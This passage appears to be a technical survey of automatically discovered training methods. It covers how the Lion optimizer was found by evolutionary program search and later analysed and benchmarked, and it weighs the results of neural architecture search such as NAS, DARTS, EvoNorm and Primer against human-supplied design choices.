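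Some of these formulas worked on larger networks. An image model small enough to run on a phone reached 73.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet when trained with PowerSign, against 73.5 with RMSProp. PowerSign also did better than Adam on a translation system, but worse on a small language model. The Lion team later trained a vision transformer (an image network with the same kind of layers as a language model) and got about 77.4 per cent accuracy with either PowerSign or AddSign, against 78.9 with AdamW.

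The fixed list also ruled out some designs. Bello's team computed the running average of the gradient outside the formula, always with a decay rate of 0.9, so a formula could use this average but not change how it was computed. Lion averages gradients over a period about ten times as long and gives the newest gradient extra weight at every step, which no formula in this space could do.

### Programs that control their own memory

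*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced Lion, replaced the formula with a short program that runs once per training step. The program receives the weights, their gradient, the current value of a learning-rate schedule, and two memory variables that start at zero. It returns the change to the weights and new values for the memory. AdamW keeps its two running averages in these variables, but another program can store anything in them.

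The main text counts 45 available functions and the appendix 43. Most are ordinary mathematics, such as square roots, logarithms and sines. The list also contains the sign function, a function that clips a gradient to a given length, and

interp(x, y, a) = (1 − a)x + ay

which computes a running average in one instruction. In AutoML-Zero, the search had to build its own gradient. Here, people supplied the gradient along with the schedule, and the architecture and starting weights of the network being trained also lay outside the search.

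The search used regularised evolution, as AutoML-Zero did, with 1,000 programs that all started as AdamW. This starting version of AdamW had nine lines and left out bias correction and ε. The mutations were also similar to AutoML-Zero's, but none rewrote a whole function at once.

Each program trained a tiny network, either a three-layer vision transformer on a tenth of ImageNet or a two-layer language model. This took up to 20 minutes on one chip, compared with a fraction of a second for a program in AutoML-Zero, so avoiding wasted runs mattered much more. Before any training, a checker traced the types and shapes of the variables through each new program. If it found an error, the search mutated the parent again until it produced a valid program. The checker also detected duplicates, as AutoML-Zero did, but by analysing the code instead of running it. By the end of a search, about 89 per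 cent of new programs matched an earlier one. A search that generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs therefore had to train networks with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them.

About 70 per cent of the lines in late programs had no effect on the output. The team let these lines accumulate because each mutation changes only one line, and a useless line can become useful after the next mutation.

Progress varied a lot between searches, so the team ran five from AdamW. When these stopped improving, the team started another round from the best program found so far.

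### Random programs and tuned constants

Two comparisons show that neither luck nor tuning AdamW's constants explains the results of the evolutionary search. In the first, the team scored more than two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was still well below AdamW. In the second, the team gave two simpler methods, random search and a search that could change only AdamW's constants, four times the compute of an evolutionary search. The evolved programs, averaged over five searches, still clearly beat the programs from both methods.

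A search that could only tune AdamW's constants did worse, even with four times the compute, than one that could rewrite the algorithm. The evolved programs must therefore have gained something from their structure and not only from tuning, at least on the proxy task.

The comparison with random search is weaker evidence about evolution because the searches differed in starting point as well as method. Evolution started from AdamW, while the random programs started from nothing. The paper says the team chose AdamW to speed up the search, and it reports no evolutionary run from random or empty programs. Such a run would have been the closest test of rediscovery. It would probably have needed far more than 300,000 programs, each requiring minutes of training, since two million random programs produced nothing near AdamW.

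### Meta-overfitting in 50 searches

A program that trains a three-layer network well may fail on a large one. To measure this, the team took the best programs from successive stages of a search and tested them on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy task. At first, results on both tasks improved. Later, the proxy results kept improving while results on the larger task got worse, which the paper calls meta-overfitting.

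The search fits quirks of the small training runs, such as their length or the typical size of their gradients, just as a network can fit quirks of its training examples. The AutoML-Zero program that set its learning rate from the length of a vector had the same fault.

The decline began about 15 per cent of the way through one search and about 90 per cent of the way through another. Across 50 searches, half began to meta-overfit early, but a long tail began much later. The later a search began to meta-overfit, the better its programs did on the larger task. A single search is therefore a poor guide to what this method can find, and choosing the program with the highest score on the proxy task is unreliable.

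The team chose programs in stages instead. A promising program had to beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the proxy before the team tried it on a task a hundred times larger. The final targets were still more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy and required several days of training on 512 chips.

This procedure needs compute but hardly any knowledge of optimizers. A system without human know-how could follow it by comparing new programs with its own best earlier one. It would still have to learn that improvement on small tasks can be misleading, and it could learn this from the same two curves.

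### From the discovered program to Lion

The published form of Lion is a simplified version of the program the search produced. The raw program has 21 lines, several of which do nothing. It calls the sign function once, in a line whose result it never uses. Software removed the useless lines, which left 12 after some rearrangement. People then shortened the program to six.

| Lines of the 12-line program | What they do | What people did with them |
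|---|---|---|
| g = clip(g, lr) | limit the length of the gradient | deleted them |
| g = arcsin(g) | change small numbers very slightly | deleted them |
| m = interp(g, v, 0.899) | mix the new gradient with the memory v | kept them |
| m2 = m * m, abs_m = sqrt(m2), update = m / abs_m | divide m by its own size | replaced them with sign(m) |
| v = interp(g, m, 1.109) | update the memory | rewrote them as a moving average |
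| wd = w * 0.4602, update = update + wd | add weight decay | kept them |
| lr = lr * 0.0002, update = update * lr | set the size of the step | kept them |
| m = cosh(update) | compute a value that the next step overwrites | deleted them |

The square root of m² is m without its sign. If m is −3, the program computes −3/3 = −1, and if m is 0.002, it computes 0.002/0.002 = 1. Together, the three lines compute the sign function, except when m is exactly zero and the division fails.

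These lines also show how much the starting point helped. The search kept AdamW's division and square root but replaced the average of squared gradients with the square of m. This small change to a line that people had written produced the sign function.

The memory update looks stranger, because its constant is larger than 1. With the printed constants, the two interpolations are

m = 0.101g + 0.899v

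v = −0.109g + 1.109m

Substituting the first into the second gives

v = −0.109g + 1.109 × (0.101g + 0.899v) = 0.003g + 0.997v

which is an ordinary moving average. The program needs no second memory variable, since it recomputes m from v and g at every step. Lion's memory saving comes from this, and it was already present in the discovered program.

If m now stands for the memory, Lion reads

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

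w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. As in AdamW, η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay.

People changed a constant here as well as the layout. The raw constants, 0.9 and 1.109133, multiply to give a β₂ of 0.998, but the team describes the product as roughly 0.99 and made that the default. The difference matters because a gradient loses half its influence after 69 steps at 0.99 but only after 389 steps at 0.998. The team reports that a smaller β₂ makes training more stable, and lowered it to 0.98 for language models. The paper does not compare 0.99 with the value the search found.

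Deleting the cosh line changes nothing, because no later line uses its result. Deleting arcsin changes very little, because most entries of a gradient are far smaller than 0.1, and even the arcsine of 0.1 is 0.1002. The clip line is ordinary gradient clipping with the schedule value as its threshold. That value seems to peak at 1, which would match the usual threshold in human recipes. A threshold of at most 1 would also keep every entry of the gradient within the range where the arcsine is defined, so clipping may have been needed mainly because of arcsin. The team reports no loss of quality after deleting both clip and arcsin.

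The search found the sign update, the separate mixing of gradient and memory, and the single memory variable. People chose this program from several good candidates, partly because it was simple and used little computer memory. They also shortened the program's memory of past gradients and removed the clipping. A system without human know-how would have been left with the 12-line version. That version would probably have trained networks about as well, though nobody has published a comparison at full scale.

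### Supplied, rediscovered and new

Most of Lion's components were available when the search began. The gradient came from outside the program. AdamW provided momentum, decoupled weight decay and the division that became the sign function. People also chose the learning-rate schedule, including any warm-up.

Lion's use of the sign is partly a rediscovery. Rprop already ignored the size of the gradient and used only its sign. In 2018, signSGD also used the gradient's sign, and a second version used the sign of its running average. Its designers wanted to reduce the data that computers exchange when they train a network together. The Lion search started from neither method, but the sign function was on its list of available functions, and AdamW's first step is already almost a pure sign update.

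*Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, As Lyapunov Predicts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also finds a version of Nesterov momentum in Lion. Nesterov momentum gives the newest gradient more weight than ordinary momentum does. With a decay rate of 0.99, the newest gradient makes up 1 per cent of the average in ordinary momentum and about 2 per cent in the Nesterov version. In Lion it makes up 10 per cent of c, because β₁ sets this share independently of β₂.

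A single step shows the effect. Suppose the memory of a weight is 0.02 and the newest gradient is −0.3. Lion computes

c = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.012

and raises the weight. Ordinary momentum gives 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × (−0.3) = 0.0168, so its sign is positive and the weight goes down. The Nesterov version gives about 0.0136 and also lowers it. Lion reacts to the new gradient and still keeps a long memory of the old ones.

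The Lion team tested this part by replacing it with signed momentum that has only one decay rate. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for two sizes of vision transformer:

| Update rule | 22 million weights | 87 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.89% | 80.12% |
| Signed momentum, rate 0.9 | 78.23% | 79.54% |
| Signed momentum, rate 0.99 | 78.19% | 79.90% |
| Lion | 79.46% | 80.77% |

Without the second rate, the sign update did worse than AdamW, so Lion's advantage depended on the separate rates. They are also the best candidate for a new idea in Lion, although they too have a precedent. In 2019, Ma and Yarats proposed quasi-hyperbolic momentum, which mixes the gradient and its running average with a separate weight but does not take the sign. People had therefore already proposed each part of Lion, but the combination seems to have been new.

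The same method also produced closer copies of known optimizers. One program contains the lines

g2 = v + g²

v = interp(v, g2, 0.0015)

which simplify to v + 0.0015g². This is a plain sum of squared gradients without any forgetting, the central idea of AdaGrad, an optimizer from 2011. The program then caps the sum at π, which no human designer would be likely to choose. Another program subtracts the running average from the gradient before squaring it, as AdaBelief does, a human design from 2020. Both programs lie only a few edits away from AdamW, and the team found that shorter searches tended to produce such variants. When the team reduced the amount of data in the proxy task, the search tended to find rules that guarded better against overfitting. One of them varied the strength of weight decay with the match between weights and gradient.

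### What Lion optimises

When Lion appeared, no theory explained why it worked. The team suggested that the sign operation adds noise, which helps networks do well on new data, but chose the method because it worked. Lion was therefore a training trick, in the sense used here, found by a program.

Part of the explanation follows from rearranging the update:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ · (−sign(c)/λ)

The last bracket is always 1/λ or −1/λ, except in the rare case c = 0, so each step moves the weight a small fraction ηλ of the way towards one of these two limits. Weights between the limits therefore stay there, and any that start outside drift back in. For one vision transformer, the Lion team used η = 0.0001 and λ = 10. The limits were then 0.1 and −0.1, and at the full learning rate each step moved every weight a thousandth of the way towards one of them.

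Chen and colleagues proved that Lion minimises the loss subject to this limit, so weight decay in Lion sets a hard bound on every weight. The proof is difficult because the loss can rise for a while as momentum carries the weights past a low point, so it uses a Lyapunov function, which combines the loss with the momentum and, in the idealised case of very small steps, can only fall. *LionMuon* (2026) describes the same update as a Frank–Wolfe step, a standard method for problems with such limits, and alternates it with Muon steps.

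Later papers worked out how fast Lion converges. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) found the same rate as for plain gradient descent on mini-batches. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) found a rate that matches the known lower limit for problems of this kind. In these results, the size of the gradient shrinks with the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving it can take sixteen times as many steps. The results show that Lion works in principle, but they can't explain why it sometimes beats AdamW, because plain gradient descent has the same guarantee.

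Lion's response to very large gradients may explain more, because taking the sign, like clipping, limits the harm any one of them can do. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proved that Lion still converges when gradient noise is occasionally extreme. It also notes that Lion is the same as signSGD with momentum, apart from weight decay, when β₁ and β₂ are equal.

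The theory of Lion, which played no part in the program's search, also helped researchers understand Muon, an optimizer designed by people. Chen's team had defined a family of optimizers by replacing Lion's sign function with other functions, and *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* shows that Muon belongs to this family. Where Lion limits the size of each weight, Muon with weight decay limits how much a table of weights can stretch its input. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) uses the same kind of Lyapunov function to analyse Muon.

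### How Lion compares with other optimizers

Lion's advantage varied across the original tests. On a vision transformer with 87 million weights and little data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures), Lion raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.5 to 77.4 per cent. The gain fell to 0.65 points with strong augmentation, and was 0.1 points on a ResNet, an older kind of image network. The team also trained language models with up to 7.5 billion weights on a very large collection of text. The models trained with Lion predicted the text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a human-designed optimizer, but did slightly better on average in question-answering and similar tests.

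Batch size also affected how well Lion worked. Lion uses only the sign of c, so a weight with a weak, noisy signal moves as far as one with a strong signal. Larger batches make the sign more reliable. In the team's test, AdamW worked best with 256 pictures per batch and Lion with 4,096. The proxy tasks had used only 64, so the search could not have selected Lion for its performance with large batches.

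In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) independently compared 11 optimizers on language models. They tuned each optimizer, training about 2,900 models in all. Lion did poorly on models with 124 million weights when batches were small. It did much better with batches eight times larger, and overtook AdamW when the warm-up was also longer. Doubling the batch size again put Lion among the better methods, behind AdEMAMix and MARS, two human designs that also build on AdamW.

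With 720 million weights, Lion fell behind AdamW again, even though the batches now held a million tokens. AdEMAMix and MARS led by a wide margin, and Semenov and colleagues conclude that Lion and signed momentum "scale poorly". Lion also became more sensitive to the learning rate as models grew. When they moved from 124 to 210 million weights, they had to halve Lion's learning rate but could keep AdamW's the same. On a model made of several specialised sub-networks, AdamW clearly beat Lion over a long run.

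This is the better evidence about language models, because the group wasn't testing an optimizer of its own and tuned all of them in the same setting. It covers only models up to 720 million weights and measures only the loss, so it doesn't contradict Lion's results on images. But it shows that Lion is not a general replacement for AdamW, even though it passed tests on tasks a hundred times larger than the proxy. The gains from an optimizer often shrink as models grow, whether a person or a program found it.

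In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models, Ranganath (2026) still calls AdamW the reference for most training. Lion's lasting advantage may be that it uses less memory. It stores one fewer running average than AdamW, which saves about 4 gigabytes per billion weights at full precision.

### Sign updates again, from 500-step runs

In December 2025, a much smaller search also ended with a sign in its update. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, evolved 50 optimizers for 50 generations, which took about 13 hours on a single graphics chip. Each candidate added up to four terms from a list of seven, with a coefficient for each. It also had settings for the decay rates, warm-up, cosine decay, clipping and bias correction. The score came from three image tasks with training runs of 500 steps. The winning update was

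w ← w − η(0.73 · sign(g) + 3.63 · m/(√v + ε))

plus weight decay. The second term is the main part of Adam. On CIFAR-10, the new rule scored 0.697 after 1,000 steps and Adam 0.647, where the score is mostly test accuracy.

Marfinetz calls this an independent discovery and says that, together with Lion, it is converging evidence that sign updates work. That claim is too strong, because the sign of the gradient was one of the seven terms on the list and the starting population already contained Adam, AdamW, RMSProp and plain gradient descent. The search only had to find that adding a sign term to Adam helps, which is a choice among a few options. The paper also reports only one search and does not compare the result with Lion.

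The improvement may come from larger steps and the learning-rate schedule rather than from the sign. When gradients are steady, m/√v is close to 1, so the two terms add up to about 4.36, the sum of their coefficients. With the evolved learning rate of 0.0012, a weight then moves by about 0.005 per step, five times as far as under Adam's usual rate of 0.001. The evolved rule also uses warm-up and cosine decay, and the paper describes no tuning of the standard optimizers. Adam with a higher learning rate and the same schedule might have closed much of the gap.

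The search switched off bias correction and chose a warm-up of 100 steps. Marfinetz suggests that warm-up does the same job as the correction, since both keep early steps from being too large. The substitution works only because the search also changed the decay rates. With Adam's usual rates of 0.9 and 0.999, switching off the correction multiplies the first step by 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2. With the evolved rates of 0.855 and 0.936, it multiplies the step by 0.145/√0.064, or about 0.57, so the step gets smaller.

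## Neural architecture search: how much the search found and how much people supplied

The searches described so far mostly looked for a rule to train a network that people had designed. In neural architecture search (NAS), a program instead proposes the layers of a network and the connections between them, and people choose the recipe for training each proposed network. Some of the tricks in the first section, such as skip connections and batch normalisation, are part of the architecture, so NAS could in principle rediscover them, but in nearly all of these searches people supplied them as ready-made parts.

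### A network that designs networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, dates the field's modern revival to this experiment.

The controller describes an image network one layer at a time. Every layer is a convolution, and its small grids of weights are called filters. For each layer, the controller picks a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7 and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also decides which earlier layers feed into this one. The program then builds the network, trains it on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and measures its accuracy on 5,000 held-out pictures. The reward R is that accuracy cubed, and the controller's own weights change in proportion to

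(R − b) · gradient of log P(choices)

where P is the probability that the controller gave to the choices it made and b is a running average of earlier results. Suppose b is 0.73. A network with 95 per cent accuracy earns 0.95³ = 0.86, so the controller becomes more likely to make the same choices again. A network with 85 per cent earns 0.61, and its choices become less likely.

The controller tried 12,800 architectures, with 800 networks training at once on 800 GPUs. The survey says this took two weeks, but a later paper by Zoph's team says 28 days.

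Every network that Zoph and Le's controller could describe used convolution, ReLU and batch normalisation, and was trained with Nesterov momentum and weight decay, using settings from an earlier human design. Zoph and Le describe their method as "starting from scratch", which fits the controller, since it started with random weights and so had no useful preference for one design over another.

The controller could choose which skip connections to include, and its best 15-layer network had many of them. That network's error rate was 5.50 per cent. The rate rose to 7.97 per cent when Zoph and Le removed all the skip connections, but only to 5.56 per cent when they instead connected every layer to every other. Skip connections therefore lowered the error by about 2.5 points, and the controller's choice of which to include accounted for only 0.06 of that. Most of the gain came from the option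 of using skip connections, which people had supplied.

People also contributed to the headline result, an error rate of 3.65 per cent. Zoph and Le fixed two pooling layers (which shrink the picture by summarising neighbouring values) at set depths, and the controller designed a 39-layer network around them with an error of 4.47 per cent. After the search ended, they tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the time at which the learning rate drops. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which brought the error down to 3.65 per cent. DenseNet, a human design from the same year, had an error of 3.74 per cent in one version and 3.46 per cent in another.

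### Searching for a cell

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) reduced the computation needed for the search by searching for small modules, called cells, instead of a whole network. People stack copies of the cells to build a network of any size. There are two kinds of cell, one that preserves the image's height and width and one that halves them.

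A cell consists of five blocks. To build each block, the controller picks two inputs from the values available so far, picks an operation for each, and either adds the results or places them side by side. The 13 operations include several kinds of convolution and pooling, and the identity, which passes its input on unchanged. Zoph and colleagues chose them "based on their prevalence in the CNN [convolutional neural network] literature". They describe the overall layout as "manually predetermined". Each cell receives the output of the cell before last as well as that of the previous cell, so a form of skip connection is present before the search begins.

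The five blocks offer 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 720 combinations of first inputs and 720 of second inputs. There are also 13¹⁰ choices of operations and 2⁵ ways of combining results, so one cell has about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible descriptions and a pair of cells has about 5 × 10³⁶. Many of these describe the same network, but the space is still far too large to search exhaustively.

Even so, random search did fairly well in this search space. After only 20 epochs of training, the controller's best network was just over 1 percentage point more accurate than the best from random search. Zoph and colleagues took the small gap as a sign that their space was "well-constructed". That explanation gives more credit to the people who designed the space than to the search.

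A large network built from the best cell found on CIFAR-10 reached 82.7 per cent accuracy on the much larger ImageNet, 1.2 points above the best published human design. The cell therefore still worked well at larger scale, which neither VeLO nor Lion did consistently. People had designed the layout so that the same cell could work at any depth and image size, which probably helped.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, 2018) ran the fairest comparison of search methods in this space. They gave evolution, the controller and random search the same training code and the same budget of 20,000 networks, and repeated each search five times. A single search took about seven days on 450 GPUs. Evolution and the controller ended with similar accuracy, though evolution got there sooner and found networks that needed less computation. Both beat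 random search, so the search methods contributed something. But the evolutionary runs started from random cells in the same human-made space, and people again set the number of cells and filters in the final networks.

### Evolution from a single layer

*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) makes the strongest claim to have started from nothing. The search began with 1,000 copies of a single-layer network that had no convolutions and classified images very poorly. After several days of evolution, with no human involvement once it had started, the best network classified 94.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Five runs averaged 94.1 per cent. ResNet, a standard human design, had reached 93.4 per cent.

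At each step, one of 250 worker programs picks two networks at random and deletes the less accurate one. It copies the other, applies one random mutation and trains the copy for 25,600 steps. There are 11 mutations:

| Mutation | What people supplied with it |
|---|---|
| Insert a convolution | a complete layer with 3-by-3 filters, with or without batch normalisation and ReLU |
| Remove a convolution | the convolution as a unit that can be removed whole |
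| Change the filter size | odd sizes only |
| Change the stride (how far the filter moves at each step) | powers of two only |
| Change the number of channels (the filters in a layer) | a range from half to twice the old number |
| Insert a one-to-one connection | a layer that passes its input on unchanged |
| Add a skip connection | the complete trick, in one step |
| Remove a skip connection | the skip connection as a separate part |
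| Change the learning rate | gradient descent with one adjustable rate |
| Keep training | more backpropagation, starting from the parent's weights |
| Reset the weights | a human method for choosing the scale of random starting weights |

Real and colleagues chose these mutations "for their similarity to the actions that a human designer may take". They argue that a poor starting point and a large search space keep the experimenter from "rigging" the outcome, a worry Chalmers also had about evolving backpropagation. But a poor starting point does little to prevent rigging if one mutation can add a convolution with batch normalisation and ReLU. In AutoML-Zero, by contrast, evolution had to assemble even a plain layer from single arithmetic instructions.

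Every network in the population was trained with backpropagation, so evolution didn't have to find it and it isn't among the mutations. The training used a momentum of 0.9, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the training pictures. A child network also inherited its parent's weights wherever the shapes matched, so the final network carried weights that backpropagation had been adjusting for many generations. When Real's team switched off this inheritance, accuracy fell to 92.2 per cent.

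Evolution did find how many layers to use, how to arrange them and how wide to make them. It made some choices that look strange to a person, such as stacking convolutions with no nonlinear step between them, which gains nothing, and applying batch normalisation and ReLU twice in a row. It often tried skip connections and then rejected them, so this experiment gives little support even for the claim that search reliably keeps them when they are available. Wide ResNet, a human design with 96.0 per cent accuracy, was also within the search space, but none of the five runs matched that accuracy.

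Each generation inherited its parent's weights and continued training at a new learning rate, so a form of learning-rate schedule could evolve. These schedules might show whether the search rediscovered learning-rate decay, but the paper doesn't analyse them.

As a control, Real's team deleted and copied networks at random, without regard to accuracy. The best network reached 87.3 per cent in the same time on the same machines. So selection mattered, but random combinations of these parts, trained by this recipe, still scored far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The comparison is also somewhat biased in evolution's favour. Random changes produced mostly small networks, and the control did about 450 times less arithmetic than a normal run. Some of the 7-point gap may come from the evolved networks' greater size and longer training.

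Inherited weights also distorted the score, so the search selected partly for training time. A network that received the "keep training" mutation several times had trained longer and could beat a better architecture that had trained less. When Real's team reset all the weights in populations that had stopped improving, accuracy dropped and then climbed higher than before. A system without human know-how would have to detect this problem itself, as it would meta-overfitting.

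### Comparisons with random search

By 2019, many teams were reporting better architectures from searches that used less compute. They often compared their results with only a few random architectures, and in one case with just one. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search an amount of compute similar to that used by DARTS, a leading method.

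DARTS makes the choice of architecture continuous so that gradient descent can optimize it. Each connection in a cell starts as a weighted mixture of all the available operations. Training adjusts the mixture along with the network's own weights, and DARTS then keeps the operations with the largest shares of the mixture.

Li and Talwalkar tested two kinds of random search in the same space. The first used early stopping: it trained hundreds of random architectures briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this until few were left. The second used weight sharing, so all architectures shared one set of weights. For each mini-batch, the program picked a random architecture and updated only the weights it used. The program could then score thousands of architectures without training them separately, and only the most promising went on to full training.

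| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 | Perplexity on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline reported with DARTS | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, published result | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 56 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 56 equally likely words. Penn Treebank is a standard collection of text for such tests.

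In its best runs, random search with weight sharing came close to DARTS on images and slightly beat it on text. Over six runs on CIFAR-10, its error ranged from 2.85 to 3.00 per cent and averaged 2.92, and a second run on text ended at a worse perplexity of 56.5. Li and Talwalkar had also tuned its settings, such as the size of the shared network. DARTS seems to have kept a small advantage on images, but any advantage on text was no larger than the variation between runs.

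They also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences. None provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, including the search code and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). If repeating a search with another seed changes the result by as much as the claimed gain, the gain may be due to chance.

### The training protocol

Random search still involves selection, since it tries many architectures and keeps the best. In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) used a weaker baseline, the average performance of architectures drawn at random from the search space with no selection. They tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, and trained all sixteen architectures with that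 method's own training protocol, meaning everything about the training except the architecture.

On CIFAR-10, the largest gain of any method over random sampling was 0.69 percentage points. In 13 of the 40 pairings of method and dataset, the searched architectures did worse than the random ones. Yang and colleagues point out that most of the methods had been tuned on CIFAR-10, which may be why results varied more on the other datasets.

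They then reversed the experiment, holding the architectures fixed and changing the training. They drew eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them with ten protocols. The simplest just trained each network for 600 epochs. The most elaborate added the following:

- Cutout hides a random square of each training picture.
- DropPath switches off random paths through the cells during training.
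- An auxiliary tower is a second output partway through the network, whose error also counts towards the loss.
- AutoAugment changes the training pictures, for example by rotating them or altering their colours.
- Training lasts 1,500 epochs instead of 600.
- The network has more channels.

Accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between the simplest and the best training protocols. With the best protocol, the most accurate of the eight random architectures reached 98.15 per cent, only 0.25 points below the record that years of architecture search had produced by then.

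Several further tests show how little depended on the details of the cell:

| Change | Difference in CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the simplest to the best training protocol | more than 3 points |
| From the worst to the best of 214 random architectures | 1.38 points |
| From random sampling to the most successful search method | 0.69 points |
| From the usual operations to a deliberately poor set | 0.18 points on average |
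| From one random seed to another | 0.13 points on average, 0.39 at most |

The seed also affected the ranking. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, about a quarter of all pairs swapped order (the rank correlation was 0.48). A search that trains each of two such architectures once will often pick the worse one.

The results of the earlier searches fit this pattern. Zoph and colleagues built a small network from the cell their search found. Its error was 3.41 per cent, which fell to 2.65 when they added cutout. Without cutout, their larger network was slightly worse than a human design of about the same size (2.97 against 2.86 per cent), but with cutout it was slightly better (2.40 against 2.56).

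Something similar happened with text. Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, and a model with 25 million weights built from the cell they found had a perplexity of 64.0. At the time, that was better than any model built from the LSTM, a human design from 1997. People later trained an LSTM of nearly the same size with better regularisation and got a lower perplexity of 57.3.

A system without human know-how would therefore do worse than the reported accuracies suggest. Most of these searches looked only at architecture, and people added cutout, DropPath and the other training tricks. Without those tricks, the same searches would still produce the architectures but lose much of the accuracy. Even the simplest protocol used some know-how, because it kept momentum, weight decay, gradient clipping and a cosine schedule. An experiment that removed those as well would test rediscovery more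 directly, and its accuracies would probably vary more.

The 3 points slightly overstate the contribution of human tricks. Longer training and more channels mainly require more compute, and a system could discover by trial that they help. AutoAugment itself came from an automated search, although people supplied the list of ways to alter a picture.

Architecture matters, but it varies little within the DARTS space because people had already fixed the most important features. Every network in the DARTS comparison could use convolution, for example. Removing the skip connections from Zoph and Le's network worsened its performance by 2.5 points, which is close to the effect of the whole training protocol.

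### Searches with smaller building blocks

Yang and colleagues hoped for search spaces that contain bad networks as well as good ones, because the value of a search can be measured only where some choices are much better than others. One way to create such a space is to replace whole layers with simpler operations, which makes good candidates rare, as they were in AutoML-Zero's space. Two later searches used small operations for one part of the network and left most of the rest as people had designed it.

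*Evolving Normalization-Activation Layers* (2020) looked for a replacement for batch normalisation followed by ReLU. Most architecture searches treat a convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU as a single block. This search replaced the last two with one formula built from low-level mathematical functions. It started from random formulas, in a search space the paper describes as "highly sparse". People supplied the surrounding image networks and the list of functions, which included means and variances over the same groups of values that existing normalisation layers use.

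The best-known result is EvoNorm-B0. Leaving out a final learned scale and shift, it computes

x / max(s, v·x + r)

where s is the spread of a channel's values over the mini-batch, r is their spread within the current picture, and v is a learned number. Take s = 1, r = 0.5 and v = 1. An input of 0.2 stays at 0.2 and an input of −2 stays at −2, but an input of 2 becomes 2/2.5 = 0.8. However large the input, the output stays below 1. So the formula normalises and bends the signal in the same step, whereas human designs do one and then the other. It also never subtracts the mean.

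According to the paper, EvoNorm-B0 consistently outperformed batch normalisation with ReLU. The search found the arrangement and left out two parts people had considered standard, the subtraction and the separate ReLU. Spreads were already on the list, so the search did not have to come up with the idea of dividing by the spread from nothing. The formula did not replace the human designs. Convolutional networks mostly kept batch normalisation, and large language models generally use layer normalisation or RMSNorm, as Beam does.

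*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for a better Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The researchers wrote the Transformer as a program of basic operations and used an evolutionary search to modify it, scoring each version by how well a small language model learned with that architecture. Like Lion's, this search had a warm start, so attention, normalisation and skip connections were in place from the beginning.

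Most of the improvement came from two changes. One squares the output of the ReLU, giving max(0, z)², so an input of 3 gives 9 and negative inputs still give zero. The other adds a small convolution inside the attention layers, which mixes each word's values with those of the words just before it. So's team identified these changes by testing the evolved program's parts separately, much as people had done with AutoML-Zero's programs. They report that, at 500 million weights, the new architecture needed about a quarter of the original's training compute to reach the same quality, and that the advantage held at larger sizes.

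Squared ReLU has stayed in use longer than EvoNorm. NVIDIA used it in its Nemotron-4 language models of 2024, the largest of which has 340 billion weights. This shows that a change found in small networks still worked in one thousands of times larger, though it isn't a controlled test of how much the change helps. The change takes a single multiplication, and the evolutionary search could find it because people had already built a network in which it was useful.

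## What small experiments reveal about large training runs, and what search costs

Squared ReLU helps small models as well as large ones, so a search that uses little compute could find it. Warm-up, clipping and some kinds of normalisation mostly prevent failures that don't occur in small networks at ordinary settings. A search that needs thousands of trials has to run them on small networks, so it may miss these methods.

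### Making a small model fail like a large one

Teams that train large Transformers have reported runs that broke down with settings that had worked at smaller sizes. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two of these failures in small models by raising the learning rate, so these two can be studied without large runs.

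One failure occurs in the attention layers, which set how much each word draws on the others. For each word, the layer computes a list of numbers called a query, along with a similar list, called a key, for every word it might draw on. Multiplying a query by a key gives a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into shares that add up to 1. Logits of 2 and 1 give shares of 73 and 27 per cent. Logits of 200 and 100 give the first word practically everything. Small changes to either logit then barely change the shares, so there is almost no gradient to train the layer. Queries and keys both grow with the weights, and doubling both quadruples the logit.

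Engineers had run into this problem in an image model with 22 billion weights and fixed it by applying layer normalisation to the queries and keys (QK-layernorm). Wortsman's team saw the same failure in small models at high learning rates, and the same fix worked. With QK-layernorm, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, a thousand times the lowest rate they tested.

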